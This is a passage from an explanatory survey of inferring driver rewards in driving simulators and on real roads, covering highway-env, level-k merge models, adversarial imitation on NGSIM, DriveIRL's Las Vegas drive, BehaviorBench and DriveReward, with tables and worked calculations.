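| Stay at 20 m/s | 0 | 6.67 |
| Speed up safely | 4 | 9.33 |
| Speed up and crash at once | −0.6 | 0.27 |
| Highest crash probability worth accepting | 87% | 29% |

The same four default terms therefore describe either a reckless driver or a somewhat less reckless one, depending on a setting that looks like a mere convenience. Experimenters using highway-env to test reward inference should treat the rescaled reward as the true one, and should include in the method's inputs the fact that crashes end the run.

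The default reward has no term for following distance. According to the documentation, a sensible driver keeps a safe distance anyway, because the car in front could brake at any time. An observer who includes following distance as a possible reward feature could mistake this caution for a dislike of being close to other cars.

The simulator's own planner can make a similar mistake about traffic. It assumes every other vehicle will keep its speed and lane, although the default vehicles do neither, and the project description, *A collection of environments for autonomous driving and tactical decision-making tasks*, warns that this can cause mistakes. If the planner is the demonstrator and crashes because another vehicle unexpectedly moves into its path, a reward inference method that models the traffic correctly may interpret the crash as a risk the planner chose to take.

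### Drivers who anticipate one another

Following rules make other cars react to the tested car, but a driver can also plan around that reaction. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues modelled this in 2016, in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*. Their self-driving car predicts how a human driver will respond to each of its possible plans, then picks the plan with the best outcome for itself:

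human's response to plan u: the h that maximises R_human(u, h)

car's choice: the u that maximises R_car(u, human's response to u)

Suppose the human's rewards in a merge are as follows:

| | Human yields | Human holds speed |
|---|---|---|
| Car merges | −1 | −10 |
| Car waits | −1 | 0 |

The human driver yields if the car merges and holds speed if the car waits. A car that gets a reward of 1 for a safe merge should therefore merge. If the car assumed that the human would hold speed either way, it would wait. The human would then hold speed, which would seem to confirm the assumption.

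The car needs the human's reward function for this plan to work. Tian, Tomizuka and Sun (2021), in *Learning Human Rewards by Inferring Their Latent Intelligence Levels in Multi-Agent Games*, group the 2016 work with methods that infer rewards using the maximum-entropy model. These methods fix in advance which driver leads and which follows, then infer each driver's reward separately, treating the other driver's full recorded path as known.

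Tian and colleagues object that this leaves out the real interaction. A merging driver might slow down because they can't tell whether the other car will make room, then speed up once it does. A method that assumes the driver already knows the other car's path can't attribute the hesitation to uncertainty, so it may instead infer a preference for driving slowly or keeping a distance.

Tian and colleagues limit how deeply each driver reasons about the other, whereas other methods assume that both drivers reason perfectly and without limit. A level-0 driver maximises immediate reward and treats other cars as stationary objects. A level-1 driver assumes the others are at level 0 and plans accordingly, a level-2 driver assumes they are at level 1, and so on. In a merge, a level-1 driver might hold back because they expect the other driver to push ahead regardless, while a level-2 driver might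 go first because they expect the other to hold back.

Nobody can observe a driver's level directly, so the method infers it together with the reward:

1. Start with a trial reward for each driver, and treat every level as equally likely.
2. Compute how a driver at each level would act under these rewards. As in the maximum-entropy model, better actions are more likely but not certain.
3. After each recorded action, raise the probability of the levels that made it likely and lower the others.
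4. Adjust the reward weights so that the recorded actions become more likely, averaging over the possible levels, and return to step 2.

If a level-1 driver would merge with probability 20% and a level-2 driver with probability 60%, observing one merge raises the probability that the driver is level 2 from 50% to 75%. The update depends on the trial reward because that reward affects how each level would act.

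Tian and colleagues first tested the method on 30 simulated merges by drivers of various levels. The inferred weights correlated strongly with the true ones. The researchers describe the comparison with other methods in this test as mainly a sanity check, since the simulated drivers followed the researchers' own model.

They then used real merges from INTERACTION, a collection of recorded traffic, with 30 for training and 15 for testing. The reward had three features, for progress, comfort and safety. One rival method assumed that every driver reasons one step deep, and the other used fixed leader and follower roles. Each method then had to reproduce the test merges:

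| Method | Average distance from the recorded paths | Decisions to yield or not that match |
|---|---|---|
| Inferred depth of reasoning | 10.86 | 93% |
| Everyone reasons one step deep | 17.38 | 73% |
| Fixed leader and follower | 24.02 | 60% |

In one complicated test merge, the one-step method had both simulated drivers try to yield until the lane ended and the merging driver had to go. The fixed-role method had the wrong driver yield. The comparison is small, though. The percentages match 14, 11 and 9 correct out of 15 merges, so the best two methods may differ by only three.

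The inferred preferences differed too. With inferred levels, the merging driver balanced all three features, while the driver already in the lane cared more about progress and comfort. Tian and colleagues find this plausible because drivers with the right of way tend to leave safety to others. Under the one-step method, both drivers appeared to value mainly safety and comfort. With fixed roles, the weights for the driver in the lane settled on either safety or progress, depending on the random starting point. All three methods used the same recordings and features, so the assumptions about interaction had a large effect on the inferred preferences.

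The first set of preferences may still be wrong. A driver who goes first may care little about safety or may expect the other car to yield, and in many merges both explanations fit. The test also scored each reward together with its own model of interaction, so it can't show which of the two was responsible for the result. The method also assumes that a driver's level stays constant, although Tian and colleagues noticed drivers in the recordings briefly competing at the start of a merge to reason further ahead than each other.

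### What breaks when learned cars meet

Another approach is to train the surrounding cars to imitate people. The NGSIM dataset has 45 minutes of driving from US Highway 101 and 45 minutes from Interstate 80 near San Francisco, with positions recorded ten times a second.

*Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* trained one car at a time on these recordings. The other cars replayed their recorded paths, but a replayed car switched to the Intelligent Driver Model if that model called for braking harder than 2 m/s² to avoid hitting the tested car from behind. In the earlier example, cutting in at 20 m/s would trigger the switch, but cutting in at 25 m/s would not.

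Each model was tested on 1,000 ten-second scenes, 20 times each. Behaviour cloning predicted best over about two seconds, but adversarial imitation stayed on the road far better. The adversarial model also rarely braked hard, and on straight stretches it kept making small steering corrections to the left and right.

A car that used the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, which should not collide at all, crashed about as often as the best adversarial model. The researchers suggest that this may be because the other cars could not fully react to the tested car. If so, some of the crashes in the test are due more to the replayed traffic than to the driver model, and a low crash rate depends partly on staying close to the path that the recorded driver took.

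Bhattacharyya, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation*, asked what happens when copies of such a model drive many of the cars. Even if each of 100 cars independently had only a 1% chance of making a serious mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake would be 63%. On a road, the mistakes are not independent. When one car drifts, its neighbours face a situation that never came up in training and make mistakes too. The model was trained among human drivers, so a road full of its imperfect copies is a new environment for all of them.

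Their solution was to train the cars together. All the cars share one policy, and one classifier-like network, the *critic*, scores how human each car's driving looks. They added ten cars every 200 rounds of training and finished with 100. In tests with 100 controlled cars, the jointly trained version stayed closer to the recorded paths than the version trained on a single car, especially near the end of the 20-second runs. It also had fewer collisions, less hard braking and less driving off the road. As the number of controlled cars grew, the single-car version deteriorated much faster than the jointly trained one.

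Joint training makes two strong assumptions: every car has the same reward, and that reward depends only on the state and the car's own action. Bhattacharyya and colleagues acknowledge that real drivers value smoothness and distance differently, and that a driver may want to change lanes only if others aren't doing so. The assumptions work well enough to produce realistic traffic, but the shared reward rules out differences between drivers that reward inference might be used to find.

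Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2020) deal with such differences by adding a code for driving style. They filled an oval track with rule-based cars of four types: aggressive, passive, speeding and tailgating. Their method assigns a style code based on a short stretch of a car's driving, then simulates how the car would continue in that style. Over 30 seconds, it predicted speed and position better than the methods without a suitable code. Aggressive and tailgating cars tended to bunch up behind passive ones, so an observer who looked only at speed could mistake an aggressive driver for a passive one.

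### Which methods produce a reward

| Method | Main product | Reusable reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed leader and follower | Feature weights | Yes, given a model of the other drivers |
| Inferred depth of reasoning | Feature weights and probable levels | Yes, given a model of the other drivers |
| Behaviour cloning | Policy | No |
| Adversarial imitation, with one car or many | Policy | No, only a training signal |
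| The 2025 adversarial traffic model | Policy | Not demonstrated |

Adversarial imitation computes a quantity called a reward. In the 2017 NGSIM study, it is −log(1 − D), where D is the classifier's probability that a piece of driving is human. If training succeeds completely, the classifier can only guess, so D is 0.5 and the reward is 0.69 for every action, which means it doesn't favor any action over another. In practice, training stops short of this point, but the remaining signal reflects the differences between people and one particular imperfect policy. The researchers say that the learned reward may be quite different from the one human drivers pursue.

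*Toward Efficient and Robust Behavior Models for Multi-Agent Driving Simulation* uses adversarial *inverse reinforcement learning* to train a policy. The classifier's output, adjusted by the offset that discourages early crashes, serves as a substitute reward. The paper evaluates only the resulting policy, even though the method's name suggests a recovered reward. Showing that the reward was reusable would require a transfer test.

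### Faster learned traffic

The 2025 model was designed to reduce the computation learned traffic needs, so that it could be used on a large scale. Many earlier models re-encode the whole scene from each vehicle's point of view at every step. The 2025 model encodes each vehicle and each piece of road in its own coordinates, then adds their relative positions, so it can process the fixed parts of the road once and reuse the result for every vehicle throughout the run. At its fastest, it generated about 340,700 vehicle actions a second on one graphics processor, nearly 12 times as many as the slower of two earlier models.

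Its researchers compared it with simpler kinds of traffic on two sets of drone recordings, from places such as junctions, merges and roundabouts:

| Traffic model | Final position error (first / second set) | Vehicles that collided (first / second set) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant speed | 16.7 m / 17.4 m | 26.2% / 22.6% |
| Behaviour cloning | 7.8 m / 10.3 m | 14.7% / 14.0% |
| New model | 7.1 m / 8.3 m | 0.4% / 0.4% |

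On the first set, cloning ended up almost as close to the real drivers' positions as the new model did, but had nearly 40 times as many collisions. Comparing only position errors would have missed most of the difference. Constant speed does badly here partly because these roads require turning and giving way. It might be more realistic on a quiet highway.

The researchers also trained the models on the first set, mostly from Germany, and tested them on the second, which includes data from China and the United States. The new model's collision rate on the second set was 0.5%, barely higher than when it had trained on that set, but its position error rose from 8.3 to 12.6 metres. It had apparently learned to avoid crashes in general, but was less able to predict where people in unfamiliar places would go.

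Speed matters for reward inference because most methods have to find a new policy for each trial reward, and training many cars together can take billions of steps. GPUDrive, a simulator that runs many scenes at once on graphics processors, can generate more than a million steps a second. At that rate, simulating a billion steps takes about 17 minutes, and doing so for 30 trial rewards would take a little over eight hours. Training would take longer because the program also has to choose the cars' actions and update the policy. According to the paper on the 2025 model, the bottleneck is often choosing actions rather than simulating the road.

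Faster simulation has also made it possible to train traffic without human driving data. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025), copies of one policy drove more than 1.6 billion kilometres among themselves in randomly generated scenes. The policy then achieved the best results to date on three driving benchmarks. Its designers wrote the reward themselves and had to tune it carefully to get human-like driving. Natural-looking traffic is therefore weak evidence that a method has found the preferences of real drivers, since a hand-designed reward can produce it too.

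## From simulated highways to real driving

Researchers can try to carry four things from a simulated highway to a real road. Each of them can fail while the others hold.

| What carries over | What would have to be true on the road |
|---|---|
| Ranking of methods | The method that did best in the simulator also does best on real driving |
| Features | The listed quantities still measure what drivers care about |
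| Weights | Real drivers make the same trade-offs between those quantities |
| Policy | The same rule for steering and speed still works |

The policy is the most likely to fail on a real road. Suppose a simulated car changes lanes in half a second and a real one takes four seconds. If the car is gaining on a lorry at 10 m/s, it needs a gap of 5 metres to change lanes safely in the simulator and 40 metres on the road. A policy that swerves when the lorry is 10 metres ahead works in the simulator but causes a crash on the road. The driver's reward weights may still be correct, because a dislike of contact doesn't depend on how fast a car steers.

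The weights are useful only if the features mean the same thing on real roads. On the toy highway, a weight of 0.2 for the right lane describes a driver who likes to keep right. On a city street, the right lane may be full of parked cars or lead to a mandatory turn. A program can still measure whether the car is in that lane, but the weight is now weak evidence of what the driver wants.

Simulator rankings of methods are hard to check on real roads because the measure of success changes. In a simulator, researchers can measure how much true reward a method loses, but on a real road they usually have to measure path error, which a method can keep low by copying habits without inferring any preferences. The simulator ranking also depends on which true reward the experimenter picked. Levine and colleagues, for example, chose the police rule because linear methods can't express it.

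### What simulated highways leave out

Missing vehicle dynamics can distort the inferred weights as well as the policy. If a simulated car is slow to respond to the brake, the driver will leave more room. A method that assumes a responsive car will attribute the extra room to caution.

Simulators also give the exact position and speed of every car, whereas a real car has to estimate them from its sensors. Some features magnify the errors in these estimates. If the car ahead is 20 metres away and the gap is closing at 1 m/s, the time to collision is 20 seconds. With errors of up to 1 metre in the distance and 0.5 m/s in the closing speed, the estimate could be anywhere from 13 to 42 seconds. A feature that clearly separates two drivers in a simulator may be too noisy to do so on a road.

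Measurement errors also affect rewards fitted to recorded traffic. The recordings from US Highway 101 are so noisy that *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* first smoothed every path. It then replaced each five-second stretch with a simple curve, because the jerk in the human paths could hardly match the jerk in the smooth paths that its method generated. The weight it inferred for jerk therefore describes the fitted curves, which leave out any small corrections the driver made.

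Other drivers' reactions matter because a driver who expects others to yield will accept a gap that would look reckless if the others held their course.

Rare events are hard to study with either recordings or simulators, so neither provides much evidence about how strongly drivers want to avoid a crash. If a child runs into the road on average once in every 1,000 hours of driving, a 500-hour recording has about a 39% chance of including at least one case. Experimenters can stage the event in a simulator as often as they like, but a participant who has recently seen it will probably be watching for it.

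A highway simulator without traffic lights can't show how much a driver minds running a red light. Real recordings also leave situations out. The recording in the 2020 study covers only 640 metres of US Highway 101 during 15 minutes of one morning.

### Simulator validity

When people do the driving, the simulator has to produce realistic human behaviour as well as realistic cars. Researchers say a simulator has *absolute validity* for a measure, such as speed or following distance, if people produce the same values in it as on the road. It has *relative validity* if a change in conditions shifts the measure in the same direction in both. For instance, people might drive faster in the simulator than on the road but slow down for a narrow lane in both.

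Relative validity is enough for some purposes, such as finding out whether a new road sign makes people slow down. It is a weak basis for inferring a reward, because the weights depend on the size of the response. This can be shown with the risk feature from the US Highway 101 study, e⁻ʰ, where h is the gap to the car ahead in seconds. Suppose a driver pays a cost of k·e⁻ʰ for risk and a cost of h for falling behind. The total is smallest when k = eʰ, so the gap the driver keeps reveals the risk weight k. With invented gaps, the results are:

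| | Gap in dry weather | Gap in rain | Risk weight, dry | Risk weight, rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 2.0 s | 2.5 s | 7.4 | 12.2 |
| Simulator | 1.5 s | 1.7 s | 4.5 | 5.5 |

Rain lengthens the following gap both on the road and in the simulator, so the simulator has relative validity. But the risk weight inferred from simulator driving is about 40% too low in dry weather and 55% too low in rain. Rain raises the driver's risk weight by 65% on the road but only 22% in the simulator. A car that used the simulator weights would follow too closely, especially in rain.

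Following distance doesn't show why a driver behaves differently in a simulator. A driver may follow more closely because a simulated crash can't hurt anyone, which changes what they are trading off. Or the screen may make 30 metres look like 40, so that a driver with unchanged preferences leaves too little room. Better graphics could fix only the second problem. A reward inference method that assumes drivers perceive the simulator's distances accurately would return the same low risk weight in both cases.

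The most direct test would be to fit a person's reward weights in a simulator and use them to predict how the same person drives on a road. Nearly everyone stays in lane and avoids other cars, so an accurate prediction wouldn't be enough. The person's own weights would have to predict their driving better than another participant's weights do. Comparing them with weights fitted to the person's road driving would also help show how much accuracy is lost by fitting them in the simulator.

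### Rewards fitted to recorded drivers

Researchers can avoid the question of simulator validity by fitting rewards to driving on real roads. These studies can't show whether the same drivers would have produced the same weights in a simulator, but they show how well the kinds of features and weights used on simulated highways describe real drivers.

The strength of this evidence depends partly on whether the test is open-loop or closed-loop. In an *open-loop* test, the method predicts a path and the researchers compare it with the recorded one. In a *closed-loop* test, the car follows its own plan and then plans again from wherever it ends up. Small errors can then build up, so only this kind of test can reveal that a car gradually drifts out of its lane.

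The US Highway 101 study was open-loop. For each of 100 drivers, the researchers cut 50 to 70 seconds of driving into 50 five-second stretches, then used 35 chosen at random to infer the driver's weights and the other 15 to test them. The stretches total 250 seconds, so they must overlap heavily. If they start at even intervals over a 60-second drive, each begins about 1.1 seconds after the one before and shares almost four seconds with it. About nine in ten test stretches would then have an immediate neighbour in the training set. The test shows that the weights fit moments very close to those used in training, but it provides little evidence about how the person drives on another day.

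The study measured the distance between the recorded car's position after five seconds and the nearest of the model's three most likely paths:

| Model | Average error |
|---|---|
| Weights fitted to each driver | 2.07 m |
| One set of weights for all drivers | 2.68 m |
| Rule-based driver | 4.50 m |
| Constant velocity | 4.99 m |

The comparison favours the inferred rewards because they get three attempts, while the rule-based driver and the constant-velocity model get one. The method's candidate paths are spaced 1 m/s apart in final speed, so neighbouring ones in the same lane end roughly 2.5 metres apart. At least one of three neighbouring candidates would end within 1.25 metres of any point along a 7.5-metre stretch of lane. The extra attempts probably account for some of the gap between 2.07 and 4.50 metres.

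The difference between individual and shared weights is more interesting, because both get three attempts. It could mean that drivers have different preferences, but the individual weights also had an advantage because they were trained and tested on the same minute of driving, in the same traffic. The shared weights came from 150 stretches driven by 20 vehicles. Testing each driver on a separate trip would show how much of the difference is due to personal preference.

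The model also used information that a real car wouldn't have. When it evaluated a candidate path, the surrounding vehicles followed their recorded future paths unless the candidate forced them to brake. Replacing these recordings with a forecast raised the error from 2.07 to 2.32 metres for individual weights but only from 2.68 to 2.72 metres for shared ones, so the advantage of individual weights shrank by about a third. The researchers explain that forecasting errors affect the risk features, which have high weights for most drivers.

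The reward they inferred only scores candidate paths that another part of the method has generated, and they say it needs further study before anyone could use it to train a driving policy in the ordinary way. The method is also too slow for real driving, taking about 30 seconds to choose a five-second path, though they didn't try to make it run in real time.

In 2015, Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard published a method for learning individual driving styles from real driving. The maximum-entropy formula requires a sum over every possible path, which can't be calculated exactly when a car can move continuously. Their method replaces the sum with the single best path under the current weights. It therefore ignores other paths, even when they are almost as good. Finding the best path again in every round also takes a long time.

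Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, approximate the sum with a sample of realistic paths instead. They generate the sample once, before training, by finding routes around obstacles, smoothing them and trying different speeds along each. When two cars are approaching the same point, the sample includes speeds for going first and for yielding. They then resample the paths so that similar ones don't count too heavily. On their data, training took 5 or 6 minutes, compared with at least 21 hours for the 2015 method.

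The data came from recordings of two American roundabouts. At one, Wu and colleagues used 113 drives without much interaction, and at the other 233 pairs of cars in which one was merging. They also tested the weights, without refitting them, on merges with different road layouts. All of this was open-loop. The average errors in metres were:

| Method | Free driving: same road | Free driving: new road | Merging: same road | Merging: new road |
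|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.066 | 0.072 |
| Single best path (2015) | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Local approximation (2012) | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Neural network reward (2016) | 3.73 | 46.70 | 1.53 | 4.69 |

The best and worst methods are the same in every column, so the ranking carried over to new roads fairly well. The three methods with a short list of features also had errors below a metre, whereas the neural network, which had to find its own features, was off by nearly 47 metres in free driving. Wu and colleagues point out that their training sets were probably too small for the network. With 80 training drives, a designer's knowledge of what matters on a road helps a lot.

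The weights were less consistent. The weight on jerk, relative to the weight on acceleration, was 0.363 in free driving and 0.007 when merging, about 50 times smaller. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that drivers pay less attention to jerk when interacting with others. But the two figures come from different roundabouts, and the merging reward has two extra features for the distance between cars. Wu and colleagues also divided each feature by its largest value in the data. If they did this separately for each roundabout, one unusually jerky drive could change the weight considerably even if drivers' preferences were the same.

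Their method can't infer how much drivers mind crashing either, because the designers limited the sample to collision-free paths before the inference began. The same issue comes up in the most ambitious test of a fitted reward.

### DriveIRL on the Las Vegas Strip

In *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022) at Motional, a self-driving car company, used an inferred reward to drive a real car. They describe their system, DriveIRL, as the first learning-based planner to use inverse reinforcement learning to drive in dense urban traffic. The data for inferring the reward were about 556 hours of driving in Las Vegas by skilled drivers in Motional's cars, cut into 182,032 scenarios of 11 seconds each. They left out scenarios with lane changes because they were mainly interested in how to follow other cars.

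The system plans in three stages:

1. It generates 50 to 150 candidate paths. Each follows the planned route at a constant acceleration, from hard braking at 5 m/s² to speeding up at 1.5 m/s². If the car is slightly off the centre of its lane, the path curves back to it.
2. A safety filter removes candidates that could lead to a collision.
3. A learned score ranks the rest, and the car follows the best one.

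The first stage already sets most of the steering, so the learned score mainly determines speed and how much room to leave.

The filter assumes that every other vehicle starts braking at 3.5 m/s². It checks whether the car could follow the candidate path for one second, brake at 2.5 m/s² and still stay at least 1.5 metres behind the vehicle in front. The braking has to build up gradually because a sudden jolt would be uncomfortable. If both cars are travelling at 10 m/s, the car in front stops within 14 metres and the car behind needs about 34. To keep its speed, the car behind therefore has to start about 21 metres back, a gap of two seconds. If it is any closer, only candidates that slow down can pass the filter. In 6% of the recorded scenarios, the human driver left a gap of less than 1.7 seconds.

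The score uses the maximum-entropy formula, with the candidates as the only possible paths. A neural network with about 88,700 parameters computes each path's reward from six groups of features: time to collision, distance and relative speed to the vehicle ahead, jerk, sideways acceleration, speed compared with the limit, and how smoothly the path continues the car's recent motion. The network ignores any collision more than four seconds away, which limits the effect of noisy estimates at longer times. It turns each group into a number between −1 and 1, multiplies that number by a learned weight and adds up the results. Because the weights apply to these numbers and not to the original measurements, they can't be read as a trade-off between, say, metres and seconds.

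The recorded path almost never matches a candidate exactly, so Phan-Minh and colleagues replaced it with the closest candidate and trained the network to give that one a high probability. They also multiplied the loss for each scenario by (1 − P)², where P is that probability. If the network already gives the closest candidate a probability of 0.9, the loss is multiplied by 0.01; if it gives 0.1, the factor is 0.81. This helps the network learn from unusual situations, but the probabilities no longer simply reflect how often drivers make each choice, which is what the maximum-entropy model uses to work out how much drivers mind each mistake.

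### Replay tests and the drive itself

Phan-Minh and colleagues first tested the system on 3,000 recorded scenarios. The tested car ran in closed loop, replanning every fifth of a second for ten seconds, but the other vehicles replayed their recorded motion.

| Driver | Hit a vehicle in front | Came within 1.5 m of one | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned score with filter | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.20 |
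| Learned score without filter | 0.3% | 1.7% | 2.35 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.5% | 1.9% | 4.48 |
| Constant speed | 16.1% | 16.6% | 3.96 |

The distances are in metres and include a small penalty for pointing in a different direction from the human driver. The researchers counted only collisions with vehicles in front, because a replayed car behind can drive into the tested car if it slows down. They also moved the car exactly along its planned path without simulating its physical response, which sometimes made the measured jerk too high. They therefore regard their safety and comfort scores as lower bounds. The safety score may not be one, however, since replayed cars can also make room for a manoeuvre that the human driver made and the tested car repeats.

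Before driving on public roads, the researchers tested the system on closed courses and in a more detailed simulator that did include vehicle dynamics. On the Strip, a trained operator sat in the car to take over when the system behaved badly or reached places it wasn't designed to handle, such as construction zones and bus stops.

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Length of drive | 11 miles | 8.5 miles |
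| Driven autonomously | 8.8 miles | 6.9 miles |
| Takeovers for undesired behaviour | 2 | 0 |

The car dealt with heavy traffic, drivers who cut in and hotel drop-off zones, though not always successfully. In one of the published video clips, a vehicle cuts in sharply and the operator has to take over.

This is evidence that a reward inferred from human driving can be useful on a public road, but the distances are very short. With no takeovers for bad driving in 6.9 miles, the true rate could be as high as one every 2.3 miles, at 95% confidence. The drives are also too short to show that the filter helped. If the car needed two such takeovers every 8.8 miles on average, with or without the filter, it would have a 21% chance of driving 6.9 miles without one.

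### How much was due to the reward

Without the filter, the car hit a vehicle in front in 0.3% of replay scenarios, compared with 16.1% at constant speed. There are three reasons to doubt the apparent implication that the learned score prevented nearly all the collisions and the filter removed only the few that remained.

The filter also influenced training. When Phan-Minh and colleagues looked for the candidate closest to the human path, they considered only those that had passed the filter. In a separate test on 1,000 scenarios, a version trained without this step had a collision rate of 3.6% instead of 0.1%. "Without filter" in the tables above means that the filter was off while the car was driving, but the score had still been trained on examples that the filter had selected.

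The choice of features mattered even more. Removing time to collision from the inputs raised the collision rate from 0.1% to 5.5%. The network learned how to use this feature from human driving, but the designers knew to include it.

Avoiding the car in front doesn't require much knowledge of anyone's preferences. The Intelligent Driver Model, which has no inferred reward, collided in only 0.5% of the 3,000 scenarios, or about 15, compared with nine for the learned score without the filter.

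The stronger evidence for the reward is how closely the car matched the human driver. Its average distance from the human path was about half that of the Intelligent Driver Model, with or without the filter. This suggests that the network learned something about how people choose their speed in Las Vegas traffic, although a formula tuned to the same drivers might have narrowed the difference.

One could isolate the reward's contribution by keeping the candidates and the filter and replacing only the learned score, for example with a rule that picks the fastest safe path. The paper doesn't report this comparison. It also doesn't test whether a reward learned in a simulator works on the road, since the training data came from the same city as the drive. It does show that designers can handle safety with explicit rules and let the inferred reward choose among the remaining options.

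### Moving between simulators in 2026

A policy can perform poorly even when it moves only between simulated environments. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) introduced the benchmark BehaviorBench, which tests the same driving program in different scenes and among different kinds of traffic. The scenes start from real recordings, but everything after that is simulated, and the rewards are hand-written rather than inferred.

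They compared several programs. One is PDM, a rule-based planner that generates 15 ways of following its lane and picks the best. Another had learned by driving among copies of itself (self-play). Its reward covered only reaching the goal, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. Higher scores are better:

| Test | PDM | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenes with a lot of interaction | 24.0 | 46.7 |
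| 1,000 random scenes | 63.7 | 58.8 |
| nuPlan Val14, mostly routine driving | 92.1 | 67.2 |
| interPlan, unusual situations | 41.7 | 42.1 |

In the first two tests, the other vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Even with the same simulator and traffic, which program does better depends on the scenes the researchers picked. PDM can't change lanes, which hardly matters on an open road but is a serious handicap on a crowded one. A ranking from a quiet simulated highway may therefore be a poor guide to how programs would rank on busy streets.

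Collision rates also depend on the surrounding traffic. The self-play policy almost never caused a collision among copies of itself, but it caused at least ten times as many among vehicles that followed the Intelligent Driver Model. Its collision rate in this unfamiliar traffic did not steadily improve over 100 billion steps of training, and a more detailed reward widened the gap between the two rates.

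Because the researchers wrote the reward, we know that it penalised collisions equally in familiar and unfamiliar traffic, and that the policy failed to generalise. Someone who inferred a reward from the policy's driving in unfamiliar traffic might conclude instead that the penalty for collisions was small.

Distelzweig and colleagues found a similar problem with driving styles. They trained one network to drive aggressively, normally or cautiously, depending on the reward weights it was given. In interactive scenes, the cautious style had slightly more collisions than the normal one. They suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can create danger. Ranking the styles by crash count would therefore give the wrong order for how much weight their rewards put on safety.

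The best overall results came from a hybrid that uses PDM until all of PDM's options look bad, then uses the self-play policy to generate alternatives. Like DriveIRL, it combines a learned component with explicit rules. But the benchmark doesn't yet include traffic lights or stop signs, and its pedestrians and cyclists replay recorded motion, so a high score doesn't yet show that a program could drive in a city.

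### A reward model trained on recorded scenes

In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to score a proposed path from a single front-camera image, the car's current motion and an instruction such as "turn left". They used recorded scenes from real roads and added paths that no human had driven there, including unsafe ones. The added paths provide examples of mistakes, which are rare in ordinary recordings.

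However, their reward is a learned version of a hand-written one, not a description of what drivers prefer. A rule-based simulator supplied the labels for collisions, staying on the road, progress, time to collision and comfort, and a larger AI model judged whether each path broke traffic laws. The human driver's path directly affects only one label, which checks whether the sideways distance between the end of the proposed path and the end of the human's is small enough.

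Scoring paths from an image introduces perception errors into the reward. On 5,000 test scenes, the model matched the collision labels 80.6% of the time and the labels for staying on the road 81.2% of the time. A car trained on this reward would sometimes lose points for driving safely and gain points for colliding with something.

Chen and colleagues then used the model, which had seen only recorded scenes, to train a driving program in a benchmark based on the CARLA simulator:

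| Reward used in training | Driving score | Successful runs | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only imitation | 40.2 | 14.5% | 42.9 |
| Predicted by the model | 51.4 | 20.8% | 19.2 |
| Calculated by rules | 55.0 | 25.0% | 14.8 |
| Rules plus the model's scores for directions and traffic laws | 57.1 | 27.2% | 11.4 |

The predicted reward produced about three quarters as much improvement as the rules did, a good result for a model that had never seen this simulator. Its scores for directions and traffic laws also added something the rules lacked. But every reward made the ride much less comfortable, possibly because nearly all the paths in the recorded scenes had a perfect comfort score, which gave the program little to learn from.

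The reward model was less useful for choosing between paths. Another driving program proposed four paths in each recorded scene. Always picking the best path would have raised the program's average score from 90.3 to 93.0, but using the reward model to pick raised it only to 90.5. The chosen paths made more progress than the program's usual ones but did slightly worse on collisions and on staying on the road.

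This transfer is also the reverse of the one that matters for simulated highways, since the model learned from real scenes and then drove in a simulator. Chen and colleagues list some of what a real car would still need. Their recordings often lack detailed directions, such as which motorway exit to take, and a model with only a front camera can't see a car approaching from behind in the next lane.
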